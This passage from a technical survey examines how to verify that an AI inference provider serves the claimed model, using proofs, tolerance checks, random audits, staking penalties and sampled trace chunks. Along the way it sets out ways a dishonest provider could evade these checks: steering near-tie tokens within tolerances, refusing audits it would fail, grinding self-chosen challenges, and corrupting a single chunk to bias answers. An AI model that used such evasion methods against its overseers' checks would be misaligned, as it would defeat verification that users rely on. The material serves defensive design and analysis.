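A larger test compared the repaired version with the 32-bit original at 334,705 positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The two models had the same top token at 84.8 to 84.9% of positions, depending on the text used to set the scales. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text, rose from 11.94 to about 12.95. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The top token was the actual next token at 50.5% of positions for the original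 and 49.2% for the repaired version. Since the two versions disagree at about 15% of positions but differ by only 1.3 points in accuracy, most disagreements probably occur where the original gave its top few tokens similar probabilities.

These disagreements add up over an answer. Only 5 of the 16 eight-token continuations (31%) were identical in the two versions. If each token had an independent 85% chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full less than once in ten million cases. A proof about the canonical model therefore can't confirm an answer from an ordinary 16-bit server, even an honest one. The provider has to serve the canonical model's own answers, and the customer has to accept that model.

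The quality lost by converting a model to whole-number arithmetic may be acceptable. Solberg measured an 8.3% rise in perplexity for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, close to TinyLlama's 8.5%, and traced about a third of that rise to the 8-bit numbers used in attention. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

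Using whole numbers doesn't guarantee an exact check. Lim and Yong's proof accepts any result within an error range for the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, and they have not shown that every value in that range leads to the same tokens. Repeated runs of their canonical model on a GPU also differed in 4 of 20 comparisons, which they attribute to the GPU's floating-point operations. By contrast, Sable's equations allow only one result for each step.

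### What extra precision costs in a proof

Yoon and colleagues tested how much precision a canonical model needs in its weights and activations, using nine models of up to 30 billion parameters. With 8-bit weights, perplexity stayed below about 1.2 times its original value. With 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold for most models, and most needed 12 or 14 bits to get close to the original. Sable also uses 8-bit inputs for its matrix products, but without this large rise in perplexity. One likely reason is that Sable chooses a new scale for every row of activations and keeps 24 bits between products, whereas Yoon and colleagues used one fixed scale per set of activations.

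Lookup tables can degrade a model more than low-precision weights do. The canonical model uses a table to find the inverse square roots that normalisation needs. At one normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A 16-bit table has 65,536 entries, so the entries were about 1 apart, and the table treated 66% of the inputs as zero. With 16-bit tables throughout, the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Moving only the normalisation tables to 24 bits reduced the spacing to 0.004 and brought perplexity back to within 0.2% of its value without tables.

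Lowering precision saved almost no proving time in tests by Yoon and colleagues. Proofs for GPT-2 Small took between 103 and 109 seconds on average at every combination of weight and activation precision they tried, from 8 to 16 bits. Shrinking two kinds of lookup table from 16 to 8 bits didn't reduce the time either, but enlarging them to 24 bits raised it to 266 seconds. A designer can therefore use 16 bits for most numbers and keep the largest tables for the steps that need them, as long as the results fit in the finite field. In a 31-bit field like Sable's, products of numbers wider than 16 bits may not fit, and each value then has to be split into several parts.

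Proving the original floating-point arithmetic would remove the fidelity problem, but it is far too slow. Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving the main matrix products of one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token, would take 34 hours, compared with 95 seconds using whole numbers. All 48 blocks would take about 67 days. They extrapolated these times from proofs of eight columns per matrix.

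### Where to set a tolerance

Suppose a verifier reruns part of a request in floating point and measures the average difference from the provider's numbers, in arbitrary units. For honest runs on other GPUs, the differences follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. For runs in which the provider has compressed its cache, they follow a similar curve with a mean of 16. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will reject some honest runs and accept some with a compressed cache.

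| Reject above | Honest runs rejected (false alarms) | Altered runs accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 13 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 14 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Raising the threshold from 13 to 16 almost eliminates false alarms, but half of the altered runs then pass. If the provider finds a smaller change that saves it money and produces a mean difference of 13, 69% of its altered runs pass at a threshold of 14. The verifier can reduce the noise in honest runs, for instance by requiring both sides to use the same type of GPU. If that halved both standard deviations in the original example, a threshold of 13 would give 0.1% false alarms and 0.1% misses.

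### Checking one operator at a time

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operator (a basic step of the model, such as a matrix product or a softmax) and uses two kinds of tolerance.

The theoretical bound follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In FP32, each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10^−8. Adding 4,096 numbers one after another takes 4,095 additions, so in the worst case the error is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. But rounding errors rarely all have the same sign. If they are independent and average zero, the error grows with the square root of the number of additions, and a bound of 0.0015% holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. Yao and colleagues use this tighter bound in practice. For an operator with several steps, such as softmax, their software carries the error through the subtraction,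 exponential, sum and division. It doesn't carry errors from one operator to the next, because worst-case bounds for a deep network would soon become too loose to be useful.

To set the empirical thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU and compared the outputs of every operator between each pair of GPUs. They recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 95th. The threshold for each percentile is three times the largest value measured for it. An operator fails if any percentile of its absolute or relative differences exceeds its threshold. For transformers, the measured differences are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

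The protocol uses these tolerances only when someone disputes an answer.

1. The model's owner commits to the weights, the list of operators and the thresholds.
2. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and posts a commitment to the input and output. A challenge window opens.
3. Anyone with the weights can rerun the request. If the result differs by more than the threshold, they can become a challenger by putting down a deposit.
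4. The provider divides the computation into slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each one. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first whose output is out of tolerance. By doing so, it accepts that slice's inputs.
5. The two sides divide this slice again and repeat the process until a single operator remains.
6. If the provider's output for that operator breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses its deposit. If not, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the empirical thresholds. This requires an honest majority on the committee.

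If the two sides halve the disputed computation each round, a dispute over one forward pass of Qwen3-8B takes 13 rounds. The challenger's reruns take 0.46 to 1.00 times as much computation as a full forward pass. Dividing the disputed computation into 8 to 12 slices each round instead reduces the number of rounds, to about three in tests on the smaller model BERT-large. For a long answer, the two sides must first find the disputed token, which would take another 12 rounds of halving for 4,000 tokens.

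The user gets the answer at once but must wait for the verdict until the window closes or the dispute ends. The window must be long enough for another party to rerun the request and object. If nobody reruns it in that time, the answer becomes final without being checked, so Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits.

The measured slowdown of 0.3% for Qwen3-8B is the difference between two ways of running the model in FP32. Weights take up twice as much memory in FP32 as in the 16-bit formats common in serving. Since decoding spends most of its time fetching weights, a provider that switched from 16 bits to FP32 would slow down by far more than 0.3%.

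### What TAO's error rates mean

Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of each of three models, where each run was a single forward pass. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3% per pass. Even at a tenth of that rate, 14% of 500-token answers would trigger at least one false alarm if the passes were independent. The safety factor of three makes a rate that high unlikely on the GPUs they calibrated. On a new GPU or software version, honest results could drift outside the thresholds, and someone would have to calibrate again.

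One test for missed tampering gave an attacker full knowledge of the model and the thresholds. The attacker made small changes to the operators' outputs, adjusting them step by step to make the model rank a chosen wrong token first. None of the 1,250 attempts per model succeeded against the empirical thresholds. When only the theoretical bound applied, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on how far the target token's score was from the top score. With the looser worst-case bound, the maximum success rate rose to 12.6%.

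The result for the empirical thresholds offers limited reassurance, because the attacker's targets were random tokens. Even in the easiest fifth of cases, the target's score averaged about 18 below that of the model's first choice, which makes it tens of millions of times less likely. A dishonest provider would often settle for the second most likely token. With thresholds at three times the measured errors, the attacker closed the gap by an average of 2.05 in these cases. If it could raise the second most likely token as far relative to the first, it could reverse any choice in which the first was less than about eight times as likely. Even with thresholds equal to the measured errors, the gap closed by 0.77, enough to overcome a twofold difference. In the example of "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, a shift of that size would let the provider choose either word.

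Yao and colleagues suggest settling near-ties with a rule fixed in advance, such as alphabetical order or a choice derived from a hash of public data. This would stop honest runs from diverging. To also stop a dishonest provider from choosing between tokens, the rule would have to cover every pair whose order the provider could reverse. If that includes tokens that differ eightfold in probability, the rule would often replace the model's most probable token with a less probable one.

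### Small errors can combine

Zamir's *A Note on Non-Composability of Layer-Wise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (2026) shows that checking each operator or layer within a tolerance is not always enough, because small errors can grow. As Lim and Yong summarise it, Zamir constructs networks that are functionally equivalent to others but in which small deviations at each layer can steer the final result. These are ReLU networks, which replace negative activations with zero.

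An error that a verifier accepts can grow in the next layer. Suppose a network computes the value 2 as the difference between two activations, 1,002 and 1,000. A verifier that tolerates relative errors of 0.1% would accept 1,003 in place of 1,002. The next layer would then subtract correctly but get 3 instead of 2, an error of 50%. Another network could compute the same function but pass on the value 2 directly, in which case the same tolerance would allow an error of only 0.002.

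Zamir's result rules out a general guarantee based on layer tolerances alone. It doesn't show that an attacker can steer an ordinary trained model in this way, because the networks in it are built for the purpose. Yao and colleagues found that honest rounding differences didn't systematically grow with depth in the three models they traced, but honest errors partly cancel, and an attacker's errors don't have to. The danger is greatest when the provider also supplies the weights, because the provider could then register a network in which small errors have large effects. For a published model, a verifier can at least insist on the published weights.

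### Sumcheck with a tolerance

A cryptographic proof can also allow approximate arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) generalises sumcheck so that the prover claims a sum is approximately equal to some value. In each round, the verifier accepts a difference whose size depends on an adjustable parameter δ.

In the earlier sumcheck example, the true sum was 100. If the tolerance δ is 0.5, a prover that claims 99.7 can pass by sending the correct polynomial. A prover that claims 97 must still send a false polynomial, but that polynomial now only has to be close to the true one at the random point. Two polynomials can be close over a whole range of points, so a false claim is more likely to pass than it would be in an exact check.

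Bitan and colleagues show that this chance depends on δ/Δ, where Δ is the error in the original claim. The protocol catches errors much larger than δ with high probability, but its protection weakens gradually as the error approaches δ. It could in principle remove the need for a whole-number model, but a verifier would still need to know how much an error of a given size affects the answer. Lim and Yong note that neither this protocol nor TAO has a theorem on how arbitrary tolerances combine across a transformer.

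### Making honest runs identical

If two honest runs always produced the same bits, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. It would then detect any deviation that changed even one bit, rounding would cause no false alarms, and the two sides could compare hashes of their activations. The main obstacle is that batch size affects the order of addition.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether batch size changes the result by computing the same row of numbers at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. With NVIDIA's standard library, the results at all eleven larger batch sizes differed from the result at a batch size of 1, for all six matrix shapes and on all three GPUs. Their own software, which performs the operations in the same order at every batch size, always gave the same bits.

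Programmers can make every operator batch-invariant by fixing its order of addition, or they can keep the standard routines and control the batches. *BlockLock* (2026) takes the second approach by always running the model with the same batch shape. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a third option, LLM-42, which generates text at normal speed, checks it afterwards and rolls back if the check fails. Only requests that need reproducible results have to go through this process. Reported costs vary widely.

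| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant operators in the serving program vLLM | More than twice the latency | *BlockLock* |
| Batch-invariant operators in the serving program SGLang | About 34% overhead | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
| Fixed batch shape in vLLM | 5.4 to 6.9% more latency | *BlockLock* |
| Fixed order of addition in FP32 matrix products | Up to 25% of matrix-product time at batch sizes up to 16, 2 to 9% at 32, none measurable on the L40S | Cooper and colleagues |
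| LLM-42 | Roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs reproducible results | *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |

The 34% figure was measured after engineers had optimised an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. Cooper and colleagues' figures compare their software with a version that they tuned separately for each batch size. *BlockLock*'s tests used batches of four requests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The overhead could be quite different in a busy service, where requests arrive and finish at different times. Fixing the batch shape also keeps the standard routines, which can give different results on different types of GPU, so the verifier would probably need the same type as the provider.

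The provider could instead run its normal software and record the settings so that a verifier can use the same ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists what affects the exact bits of the result, including the attention routine, the GPU model, the batch size and how the work is split across GPUs. During decoding, some batch sizes gave results identical to each other, but such matches became rarer for longer sequences.

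The serving program also affects a model's output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 78.62% of the GSM8K problems with SGLang and 74.07% with LMDeploy at the same batch size. An auditor who used a different serving program from the provider could mistake a difference that large for a model swap.

Requiring an exact match may also remove the speed advantage of checking a finished answer over generating it. Prefill and decoding can use different routines that produce different bits. Unless the software makes their results match, the verifier has to regenerate the answer token by token, which takes about as long as it took the provider.

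## Checking a random share of requests

At current speeds, a provider that pairs every serving GPU with a proving GPU can prove only 1 to 3% of its answers. If an auditor picks those answers at random, that share is enough to expose a provider that cheats regularly. The auditor must choose them after the provider has made its commitment.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model it claims to run.
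2. For every request, it records the numbers that a later check would need. It returns the answer at once, together with a commitment to this record.
3. The auditor announces which requests it wants to check.
4. For those requests, the provider proves that the committed record fits the model, or the auditor reruns the model and compares.
5. The provider deletes the remaining records after a deadline.

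The auditor can sample customers' requests or send similar requests of its own. Sending its own avoids reading customers' prompts, but the provider might recognise them by the auditor's account or a familiar test question.

### How many audits it takes

Let α be the share of requests that the provider handles dishonestly, and d the detection rate. The auditor checks each chosen request in full, so computation coverage is 100% and one audit exposes the provider with probability αd. The chance that N independent audits all find nothing is (1 − αd)^N, so the probability of at least one detection is

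1 − (1 − αd)^N.

To reach a detection probability P, the auditor therefore needs

N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − αd).

For P = 95% and small values of αd, this is about 3/(αd).

| Share of requests handled dishonestly (α) | Detection rate (d) | Audits for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| One in a million | 100% | about 3 million |
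| One in a million | 1% | about 300 million |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the service. Even if a check misses 99% of the wrong answers it examines, 3,000 audits are enough to expose a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

If one of a billion requests is forged, an auditor that checks 3,000 of them at random has a three-in-a-million chance of picking it, and a better check can't raise that chance.

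Targeted cheating can also escape detection because α refers to the requests the auditor draws from. A provider might alter only the answers that mention a certain company, or only those sent to one customer. If an auditor sends general questions, it may never trigger the alteration, and α is then zero for its sample. Drawing from customers' real requests makes it possible to select the altered answers, but they are still rare. A customer who knows which answer matters can request an audit of it if the provider still has the record.

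### IMMACULATE: auditing a provider with secret weights

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a system for auditing commercial services that don't publish their weights. They call a provider α-dishonest if its response to a random prompt has a probability of at least α of differing from the claimed model's, and they design the system for α = 10%. The auditor poses as a customer and reveals itself as soon as it has the answer.

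The audit has to allow for rounding, so it compares the scores (logits) given to possible next tokens rather than the text. The provider commits to its model's scores, and a 32-bit reference version of the model then computes its own scores for the same answer. At each step, the reference run uses the provider's tokens, and in mixture-of-experts models also the provider's choice of experts, so a near-tie can't lead the two runs to different tokens or experts.

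At each position, the audit converts both sets of scores to probabilities and measures the total variation distance between them, which is how much probability would have to move between tokens to make the two sets equal. In the earlier example of two honest runs, the probability of "know" fell from 49.75% to 46.64% and other words gained the difference, so the distance was about 0.03. The audit flags a request if more than a set share of its positions have a distance above a threshold, such as 0.1.

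Guo and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions from three public datasets. The honest provider used BF16, and the dishonest one used the 8-bit format FP8 or a smaller model. The ranges in the last column cover the three datasets.

| Claimed model | Deviation | Positions above 0.1, honest | Positions above 0.1, dishonest | Dishonest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
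| Llama-3-70B | FP8 | 0.017% | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8B model | 0.017% | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 0.17% | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14B model | 0.17% | 28% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 0.074% | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | FP8 | 0.0066% | 1.6% | 3.0–10.3% |

Even at 42%, the lowest detection rate for a smaller model, about 70 audits would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps the model on a tenth of its requests. The FP8 rates are low by design, because Guo and colleagues only required thresholds to catch at least 5% of FP8 requests in a calibration run, and then chose the pair with the fewest false alarms.

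They estimate the false alarm rate at less than one in 100,000 requests. With 3,000 audits a day, failing a provider after a single flag would fail an honest one on up to 3% of days, or about once a month. They therefore fail a provider only if it gets at least four flags in a day, which happens to an honest provider less than once in ten million days. If audits detect 1% of the cheating they check, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests fails on at least 30% of days, so its chance of passing every day for a month is at most about one in 40,000.

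The rule is much less likely to catch a provider that cheats on fewer requests. If the provider uses FP8 on only 1% of requests, and the detection rate is again 1%, it has about a 9% chance of failing at least once in a year. The auditor could do better by pooling a month's results, and would then expect nine correct flags and at most 0.9 false ones.

All of this depends on the false alarm rate, which Guo and colleagues estimated indirectly. They saw no false alarms in their tests and extrapolated from a curve fitted to the most extreme honest results. With 1,500 honest requests per model, seeing no false alarms is consistent with a rate of up to 0.2%. At that rate, 3,000 audits a day would produce about six false alarms, and an honest provider would fail on most days. A larger calibration run would be worthwhile before anyone attached penalties to the result.

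Recording and committing to the scores reduced the service's throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. To audit a request, the prototype runs the reference model in an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that can attest which program it is running, so the auditor has to trust the hardware rather than a mathematical proof. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU, so auditing a ten-second answer from Llama-3-70B would take more than an hour. 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests of the same length. That is 0.1 to 0.3% of the load of a service with a billion requests a day, but more than the full load of a service with a million.

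IMMACULATE assumes that a dishonest provider wants to save computation or inflate its bills. Guo and colleagues argue that such a provider gains nothing by committing to invented scores, because producing scores closer to the reference would require the computing power of a better model. They also show mathematically that billing for tokens the model never produced amounts to a model swap, but they didn't test this. Their threat model excludes providers that would spend more to steer an answer. Unlike Sable, IMMACULATE lets the provider draw the random seed for sampling, so a provider could pick an answer from several attempts and still pass the audit.

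### VeriLLM: rerunning every request

If the verifiers are allowed to have the weights, they can check an answer with a single prefill, which may take little enough compute to cover every request. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for networks in which independent GPU owners serve open models. For each request, a random draw that anyone can check afterwards assigns one machine to answer and several to verify. The verifiers rerun the model on the finished answer, check whether the activations match within a tolerance, and vote.

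The paper estimates that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference, but its own measurements suggest a higher figure. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' prefill took 33, or 2.6%. The verifiers worked in parallel, so their total computation may be higher than this elapsed time suggests. The paper also gives a formula for the ratio, the prompt's share of all tokens, and assumes a value of 1%, but the formula would give 80% for the lengths in this test. The measured 2.6% is the better guide and is still low enough to check every answer.

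In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the thresholds that Wang and colleagues chose caught 99.85% of deviations and rejected 1.9% of honest runs. The deviations included 8-bit arithmetic and verifiers that skipped their work. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests with 1% wrong, checking each request once at these rates would flag about 100 wrong answers and 188 honest ones.

Verifiers may also cheat. *It Takes Two* (2024) gives a short proof of this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma. If the provider is honest, a real check always ends in "success", so a verifier can report "success" without checking and get the same reward for less work. A scheme that pays for verdicts alone therefore can't make honest checking the best choice. But if nobody checks, providers can profit from cheating again. According to *Proof of Sampling* (2024), earlier work found that most decentralised systems settle into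 a state in which validators cheat part of the time. *Proof of Sampling* describes an audit protocol that it says makes honesty the only stable outcome under certain assumptions.

VeriLLM requires each verifier to commit to its own activations for the last token before it sees the provider's. A random draw then selects some of those activations, and the verifier loses part of a deposit if they are too far from the provider's. A verifier that didn't run the model has almost no chance of guessing them.

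The protocol also needs enough honest verifiers. Wang and colleagues assume an honest majority across the network in one place and at least one honest verifier per request in another. Because the verdict depends on a majority vote, one honest verifier may not be enough. If 60% of the network is honest and each request has three verifiers, the dishonest verifiers outvote the honest ones 35% of the time.

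A provider that loses the vote can appeal once to a larger group. In the paper's example, a provider earns 6 units for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one. An appeal costs 8, which the provider gets back if it wins. An honest provider that appeals therefore expects to end up with 6, and a dishonest one with −10. By the paper's formula, a 99% chance of a correct verdict on appeal requires about 230 verifiers if 60% of the network is honest, and about 26 if 80% is. These payoffs cover only appeals by rejected providers, so if dishonest verifiers accept a wrong answer, someone else has to dispute it.

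### When penalties deter cheating

An audit that misses most cheating can still deter it if the audit rate times the detection rate times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a provider answers a billion requests a day and uses FP8 on a tenth of them, saving 0.1 cent each time, or $100,000 a day. Under the four-flag rule, it fails the audit on at least 30% of days, so a penalty of about $333,000 for each failed day is enough to cancel the expected profit. If the provider instead forges one answer worth $1 million to it, deterring the forgery with 3,000 audits a day would take a penalty of more than $300 billion, even if the check were perfect.

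The penalty can be hard to collect if the provider is anonymous, insolvent or beyond the reach of the customer's courts. Some systems therefore require the provider to deposit a stake, and take some or all of it when a check fails. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system with two levels of checking. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun a request, but they can't impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it, and the provider loses stake unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm the output. The system assumes that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' stake.

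The stake limits how large a fraud the system can deter. If a provider loses its gain when a challenge succeeds, as Alves and colleagues assume, a $100,000 stake deters a $1 million fraud only when the chance of a successful challenge is above 91%. If the provider keeps the gain, that stake can't deter the fraud even when detection is certain. Alves and colleagues say that verification matters most when an answer triggers an irreversible action, such as a trade, or settles a dispute, such as a bet in a prediction market. In those cases the gain from one forged answer can easily exceed the stake, so the user should wait for the verdict before acting.

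The deterrence condition also leaves out the customer's loss. A shortcut that saves the provider a cent could cost the customer thousands of dollars, so a penalty set to outweigh the provider's gain may not cover the damage. Penalties also can't deter hardware faults. In their tests, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches between runs to faulty memory.

Repeated cheating can shrink the penalty. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, consider providers that lose a fixed share of their remaining stake each time an audit catches them. Suppose a provider has a stake of $1,000 and loses 20% of it per detection, and that 1% of answers are audited with a check that always catches dishonest ones. The expected penalty for a dishonest answer is 0.01 × 0.20 × $1,000 = $2, which equals a $2 gain from cheating. After the first detection, the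 stake is $800 and the expected penalty falls to $1.60, so cheating for the same $2 gain is profitable from then on.

The size of the correction depends on how likely the provider is to leave the network. With the same audit rate and share, and a 5% daily chance of leaving, Shang and colleagues find that the initial stake must be 3.8% higher. With a 0.1% daily chance, their formula gives a stake about three times as large. They estimate the gain from cheating using price differences between models, and calculate that constant cheating would raise a provider's profit by 5.4 to 8.2% on EigenAI and by 2.6 to 3.9% on VeriLLM. These figures come from a mathematical model that assumes perfect audits, and the paper doesn't report any actual cheating of this kind.

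Taking the whole stake at the first detection would solve the problem, but an honest provider could then lose its stake to a single false alarm. At VeriLLM's false alarm rate of 1.9%, this would happen after about 53 checked answers on average if each check were judged on its own. Shang and colleagues instead propose more frequent audits and larger losses for providers with a suspicious record. They also keep the stake locked for a period after a provider gives notice, so that it can't cheat and leave immediately. A provider could still return under a new name, which is profitable unless registration is expensive or newcomers face larger penalties. In simulations that deliberately started from weak penalties, the full scheme cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%.

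### When the provider doesn't answer an audit

A provider that knows it cheated on a request can refuse to supply a proof. Lim and Yong treat refusal as a separate outcome from acceptance and leave the penalty to the service operator. IMMACULATE's auditor also has a result for invalid proofs, in addition to "honest" and "dishonest", and VeriLLM sets deadlines for each step.

If refusing an audit is penalized less than failing one, a dishonest provider will refuse every audit it would fail. Suppose it cheats on 10% of requests and faces 3,000 audits. It would refuse about 300 and pass the rest, so a report that counted only failed audits would show a perfect record. The auditor could still detect the cheating from the number of refusals if an honest provider, with occasional outages, missed only about 15 audits. But a provider that cheated on 0.1% of requests would need to refuse only about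 three, which the auditor couldn't distinguish from ordinary outages.

The auditor can give a provider more time to send the proof without helping a dishonest one, because the commitment prevents the provider from replacing the record during the delay. Lim and Yong say a retry must refer to the original request, because a new request would give the provider another chance to avoid detection. If the proof hasn't arrived by the extended deadline, the auditor can count the request as failed. The provider must keep its records until the last deadline has passed, since it could otherwise claim that it had deleted them.

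## Checking a random part of one computation

Even if only a small share of requests is audited, someone still has to prove or rerun the entire computation for each of those requests. If the provider proves only a random part of each computation, the same hardware can handle more answers. However, this lowers computation coverage, the probability that a wrong step lies in the part the verifier examines. A small sample still catches most errors that affect a large part of a run, but it usually misses an error in a single place.

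### Sealing a trace and sampling it

Lim and Yong cut a model into chunks wherever it adds a result to the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token, which happens twice per layer. The chunks also include one that converts the tokens into numbers and one that computes the final scores. A model with L layers has 2L + 3 chunks in total, so TinyLlama, with 22 layers, has 47, and Llama-2-70B, with 80 layers, has 163.

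1. Once per model version, the model's owner commits to the weights, and the verifier gets a description of the chunks.
2. For each request, the provider runs the whole-number canonical model and commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks. Each boundary has a single commitment, so the provider can't claim one output for a chunk and a different input for the next.
3. An outside party records these commitments, which seals the trace. Only then does the verifier draw a random sample of the interior chunks.
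4. The provider proves that each sampled chunk turns its committed input into its committed output, using sumcheck and lookup tables. It also always proves the first and last chunks.
5. The verifier works out for itself which chunks the proof must cover and rejects if any is missing. It then checks the proofs against the committed boundaries, the prompt and the answer.

The first and last chunks tie the trace to a particular prompt and answer. In a simulated service, Lim and Yong changed a token in an answer after completing the proof, and the verifier rejected it. These two chunks don't help if the provider alters a boundary in the middle of the run before sealing, because the provider can then compute the last chunk correctly from the altered numbers.

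The verifier can ask for more chunks later, up to all of them, as long as the provider has kept the trace.

### The chance of missing a wrong chunk

Suppose b of the M interior chunks are wrong and the verifier draws s. It is equally likely to draw any of C(M, s) samples, where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from M. Of these samples, C(M − b, s) contain only correct chunks. The probability of missing every wrong chunk is therefore

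C(M − b, s) / C(M, s).

In the test with GPT-2, two of 25 interior chunks were wrong and the verifier drew three at random. The probability that all three are correct is 23/25 × 22/24 × 21/23 = 77%, so the verifier catches the provider 23% of the time.

When only one chunk is wrong, the verifier catches it with probability s/M. The table shows detection probabilities for Llama-2-70B, which has 161 interior chunks.

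| Wrong chunks | 3 chunks drawn | 20 chunks drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.9% |

A single wrong chunk is the hardest case for the verifier to catch, because each additional wrong chunk makes a random sample more likely to include one. If the provider changes only the numbers at one boundary, two chunks are wrong, because the chunk before no longer produces those numbers and the chunk after no longer turns them into the numbers at the next boundary. To leave only one chunk wrong, the provider must recompute every later chunk from the altered numbers.

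That takes about as much computation as an honest run, so it doesn't help a provider save money, but it could help one steer the answer. The provider might add a pattern of numbers at one boundary to make the model favour a certain product, then compute the rest honestly.

A provider can save a lot of computation only by getting many chunks wrong. If it skips half of the interior chunks, as in the last row of the table, even three draws will probably catch it. This assumes that the provider can't produce a valid chunk with much less work than an honest computation would take, which may not be true when the weights are secret. Lim and Yong cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the provider commits to weights that make the model trivial to compute.

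Stronger proofs for individual chunks wouldn't raise these probabilities. If the chance of a false proof passing fell from one in a billion to one in 10^30, a verifier that draws three of 161 chunks would still have a 98.1% chance of never examining the one wrong chunk. Lim and Yong's trace lacks the encoding that makes spot checks effective in Sable's polynomial commitments, so the verifier has to draw 153 of the 161 chunks to catch a single wrong one with 95% probability.

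### What partial proofs cost

Lim and Yong proved the same TinyLlama trace with five sample sizes. The last column gives the probability of catching a single wrong interior chunk.

| Random chunks | Chunks proved, including first and last | Time to commit and prove | Verification | Proof size | One wrong chunk caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
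| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving seven of the 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them, but it has only an 11.1% chance of detecting a single wrong chunk. The provider could make about 4.5 of these partial proofs in the time of one full proof. If every request had one wrong chunk, those partial proofs would expose 0.5 requests on average, while the full proof would always expose one. An auditor with a fixed proving budget would therefore detect more of this kind of cheating by ordering full proofs for about a fifth of the requests than by ordering partial proofs for all of them.

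The opposite is true when the provider cheats on a large part of each run. If 22 of the 45 interior chunks are wrong, five random draws detect the cheating 97% of the time. The partial proofs therefore expose more than four times as many requests as the full proof. An auditor worried about both kinds of cheating could draw a few chunks for most requests and all of them for some. The exact trade-off is uncertain because each row of the table is a single run and the chunks differ in size.

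In the Llama-2-70B run, committing and proving took 1,259 seconds and verification took 46.3 seconds. The verifier sampled three of the 161 interior chunks, which gives a 1.86% chance of catching a single wrong chunk. If the provider corrupts one chunk in every request, the verifier needs 160 independent audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

A larger sample would have added little to the total time, since the provider spent 48,706 seconds on whole-number inference. If drawing 20 chunks made committing and proving take four times as long, the total would rise by less than 8%, and coverage would rise to 12.4%. The prototype ran inference on a single processor thread, and with faster inference software the percentage increase in total time would be larger.

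The prototype isn't secure enough for real use because it generated the parameters of its commitment scheme locally, and anyone who kept the secret used to generate them could forge openings. A real service would need parameters from a procedure in which nobody learns that secret. Lim and Yong have a commercial interest in the protocol, since their company, TrueOpen, intends to use it in an inference network.

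### Why the challenge has to come from outside

If the challenge is a hash of the provider's own commitments, a dishonest provider can try different commitments until the hash selects a sample without the wrong chunk. In the Llama-2-70B setting, with one wrong chunk, this would take only 1.019 attempts on average.

Drawing more chunks wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the sample contained 160 of the 161 interior chunks, the provider would need only about 161 attempts, which would take about two seconds at the 12.5 milliseconds per attempt measured with GPT-2. Each attempt would take longer with a larger model, but probably not long enough to deter anyone.

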